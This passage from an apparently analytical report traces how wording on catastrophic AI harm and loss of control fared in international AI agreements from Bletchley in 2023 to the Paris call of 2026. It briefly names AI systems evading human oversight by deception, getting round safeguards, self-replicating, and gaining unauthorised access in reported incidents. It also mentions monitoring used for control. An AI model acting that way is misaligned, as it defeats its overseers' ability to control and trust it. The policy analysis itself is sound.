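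Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer who had contributed to the GO-Science paper, questioned the method as well as the priorities. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he wrote that extrapolation often gives results "no better than random", and he doubted that using it to think far ahead would achieve much. His objection applies most strongly to estimates of when a dangerous system might arrive, which GO-Science's experts put anywhere between 2025 and never. It applies less to the passive route to loss of control, because companies were already handing decisions to AI systems.

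## What later agreements kept of the wording, 2023 to 2026

Diplomats often reuse wording from an earlier text, known as "agreed language", because the governments that signed that text have already accepted the words. If governments had treated the Bletchley phrases on catastrophic harm and control this way, the phrases should reappear in the texts they signed later. But Britain was already using a different term before the summit ended.

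### Two summaries that Britain issued alone

On 1 November 2023, the day of the declaration, summit attendees met in eight roundtables. Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the third, "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI". Britain published the main points of each discussion the same day in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), acting as chair of the summit and not stating its own policy.

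Teo's group thought people could control current systems fairly easily, because the systems needed human prompts, usually failed at long-term plans and could do little in the real world. The group was unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that would "substantially evade human oversight and control". But it found insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, "if misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". GO-Science had found the same a week earlier, with the same three conditions and partly in the same words, so the group's sentence probably came from the British discussion papers. The group also raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development.

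The titles of the first and third roundtables use the scope paper's original names for its two categories, misuse and loss of control. Britain had accepted the milder "issues of control" in the communiqué it agreed with 27 other countries, but it kept "loss of control" in the roundtable title, which no other country had to sign. The points from the second roundtable mention "dangerous capabilities", which negotiators had just removed from the communiqué. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired that roundtable, but as an academic he did not speak for Chinese diplomats.

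The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which covers both days, reports that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". It also counts loss of control among "the most extreme risks of all" when describing the work of the UK's new AI Safety Institute. It records a suggestion that safety work should also take account of "accidents and mistakes", which the Declaration's drafters had left out when they paired misuse with control. The summary does not use the word "catastrophic".

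### Seoul: "severe" instead of "catastrophic"

Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024 and produced two main texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the shorter one, which the UK government published as the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They wrote that they were building on Bletchley, but they referred only to a "broad range of risks" and did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control.

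A day later at the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went into much more detail in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They described grave danger as "severe", using the word eight times, and applied it to two kinds of capability. One is helping people outside government to obtain chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying itself and adapting without permission. The UK government publicised the result in a press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

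The ministers' wording is closer to the research of 2023 than the Bletchley Declaration's is. Capability versus propensity was the central distinction in the May 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, which also referred to "the misuse or misalignment of" general-purpose models. The ministers used the same phrase about frontier models. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" was ARC Evals' name for one of its tests, and "severe" was the usual word in the July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation.

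The ministers also agreed that an AI system might evade oversight through manipulation and deception, wording that again described the system itself as acting. Seven months earlier, negotiators had cut a clause about systems that seek influence from the October draft. Twenty-five of the ministers' 27 countries had signed at Bletchley, and the other two were Mexico and New Zealand. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but were not among the 27, although Ireland took part through the EU.

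China sent representatives to the ministerial session but did not join the agreements, according to MLex (2024), a news service on regulation. Its absence fits the theory that China had wanted the softer wording on control at Bletchley, but Brazil was also absent, and the ministers had a different task. They wanted to set thresholds, meaning levels of risk that would be severe unless developers took precautions, so they needed to describe behaviour that could be tested, and "issues of control" is too vague to measure.

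EU governments had little time to influence the Seoul texts. The Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) shows that the European Commission presented drafts to member states' delegations on 8 May and submitted final versions on 13 May. The Commission revised the drafts after receiving written comments, but the Council did not publish the comments or list the changes.

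### Paris and New Delhi: both phrases disappear

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, had a broader agenda that included work, culture and energy. The version of its statement sent to EU delegations for adoption is the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The participants commended Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety. The only AI risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", and they repeated none of the earlier wording on catastrophe, control or alignment.

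The wording was already missing from a leaked draft dated 30 January 2025, before the summit. Transformer's *Leaked* reproduces the full draft, which differs from the text of 7 February in only one sentence, about international discussions on governing AI. The news site compared the draft with the Bletchley sentence on misuse and control and attributed the omission to Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France and had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

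The Commission had shown drafts to member states on 14, 21 and 31 January, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The leaked version was therefore probably the one they discussed last. An earlier draft might have contained more about risk, and some delegations may have asked for more. Every EU government voted in favour in a written procedure that closed on 6 February, as the Council of the European Union recorded the next day. Fifteen months earlier they had all voted for the EU to endorse the Bletchley Declaration, though only six also joined it in their own names.

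The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement. Torchio (2025) reports in *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre, that the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, among other things. But neither the leaked draft nor the version of 7 February contains such a reference, so the Americans may have been reacting to an earlier draft or to proposals made in the talks. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, said only that the initiative was not in the country's interest, so Britain's refusal is not evidence that it objected to the absence of the Bletchley phrases.

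The United States, Britain and China endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, along with 84 other countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It is the most widely supported of these texts but contains the least about danger, and the word "risk" does not appear in it. In the section on security, the participants at the AI Impact Summit (2026) noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

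That clause may come from the Bletchley Declaration. In 2023 the governments ended their paragraph on catastrophe and control by affirming that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". Both clauses use the words "deepening our understanding of", followed closely by "potential", and "remains" suggests that the drafters had an earlier statement in mind. If that statement was Bletchley's, they changed "risks" to "security aspects" and "especially urgent" to "important". But the shared words are common, and the participants did not mention Bletchley.

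EU papers again show part of the negotiation. The Commission announced in mid-January that it intended to take part in the talks, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). On 10 February delegations received a "revised" draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Its security paragraph is identical to the one in the version the Council circulated for endorsement three days later and the one in the final text. Any dispute over that paragraph must therefore have ended by 10 February.

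### Two calls in the autumn of 2026

Stronger language returned in September 2026, outside the summit series. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They warned that frontier models pose "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". The governments at Bletchley had issued their warning without such a condition, and had described the potential harm as "catastrophic" as well as "serious".

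The leaders also wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The nearest precedent is China's initiative of October 2023, which called for AI that "always remains under human control". But such phrases are common, and China was not among the 22 leaders and governments behind the appeal at its launch. Nor were the United States, Britain and France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The signatories had in mind recent incidents in which AI systems had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, whereas the governments at Bletchley had written about potential harm.

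On 9 November 2026, six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations signed a "Paris call", published in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on "dangerous misuse", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy or "model misalignment, including loss of control". As in the Bletchley Declaration, misuse comes first and control second, but the signatories used two terms that negotiators had avoided in 2023, "dangerous" and "loss of control". They also reversed the relation between control and alignment. In the Bletchley Declaration, issues of control relate to alignment, whereas in the Paris call, loss of control is one of the risks of misalignment.

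Yoshua Bengio signed for the organisation LawZero, nearly ten years after signing the Asilomar principles. The first six governments to sign were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes Emmanuel Macron as saying that the number of heads of state and government had risen to 18 by the time of a UN summit in Barbados soon afterwards. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks at that summit.

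### Whether the phrases became agreed language

None of the four texts that governments agreed at later summits contains "catastrophic", "issues of control", "loss of control" or "alignment with human intent". The table gives the nearest wording in each text, or "dropped" where there is none.

| Text | On the scale of harm | On control and alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
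| Roundtable summaries, November 2023 (Britain alone) | "existential threat" | "loss of control"; "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled" |
| Chair's Summary, November 2023 (Britain alone) | "most extreme risks of all" | "loss of control" |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | "broad range of risks" | dropped |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "severe risks" | "evade human oversight"; "misuse or misalignment" |
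| Paris statement, February 2025 | dropped | dropped |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | dropped | dropped |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | "serious risks to safety and security" | "human direction, oversight and control" |
| Paris call, November 2026 | "dangerous misuse" | "model misalignment, including loss of control" |

States did not treat the two phrases as agreed language. The Seoul ministers reused other parts of the 2023 declaration. They repeated the phrase "for the good of all", and their wording "reaffirming the particular responsibility of developers" recalls the declaration's "particularly strong responsibility". But they evidently saw no need to repeat "catastrophic" or "issues of control".

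Nobody withdrew the phrases either. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, five months after Seoul, and so accepted the original wording. As hosts, France and India wanted summits about access, growth and the public interest, and a government could leave a warning out of a text on those subjects without having changed its mind about it.

If "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" had been a standard phrase among governments in 2023, some official would probably have used it again. It looks more like wording devised for one negotiation and not needed afterwards. Whether later agreements repeated "catastrophic" is less informative, because the word is common and has many substitutes. China was not among the first signatories of any of the three later agreements that deal with human oversight or control of AI, which is consistent with Clifford's doubt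 that it would have agreed to as much a few months after Bletchley.

### "Loss of control" as a technical and British official term

While "issues of control" disappeared, researchers gave "loss of control" a narrower meaning. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at Bletchley, and Bengio chairs it. Its 2026 edition uses "loss of control" only for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". The incidents behind the September appeal would not qualify if engineers could still stop the systems, but they would fit Bletchley's looser phrase, "issues of control".

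According to the House of Lords Library's summary, the 2025 edition defines misalignment as behaviour that conflicts with human intentions or values. The negotiators had left out "values" at Bletchley, but the word was back in this report, which the same countries had commissioned. The experts judged that AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but that some had begun to show rudimentary versions of the necessary abilities. In July 2025 RAND Europe, which the British government had asked to study how to prepare for loss-of-control incidents, recommended that governments first agree on a clear, shared definition of the term.

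British officials have used the term "loss of control" freely since 2023. The science department's Central AI Risk Function, set up that autumn, counts it among the risks it works on. The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, has separate teams for control and alignment, which the Bletchley Declaration mentioned together. The control team designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, such as having people check behaviour that an automated monitor has flagged. The alignment team funds research on making systems follow human intentions. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that many experts take loss of control seriously and that it "warrants close attention".

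Sir Ken McCallum, head of the domestic security service MI5, warned in his annual threat update on 16 October 2025 that autonomous AI systems might one day "evade human oversight and control". The same phrase appears in the summary of Teo's roundtable at Bletchley. McCallum said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios and that AI "may never 'mean' us harm", but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. He did not say "loss of control", though the Library files his remarks under that heading. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, then quoted the warning in a question to the government for debate in January 2026, asking what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable".
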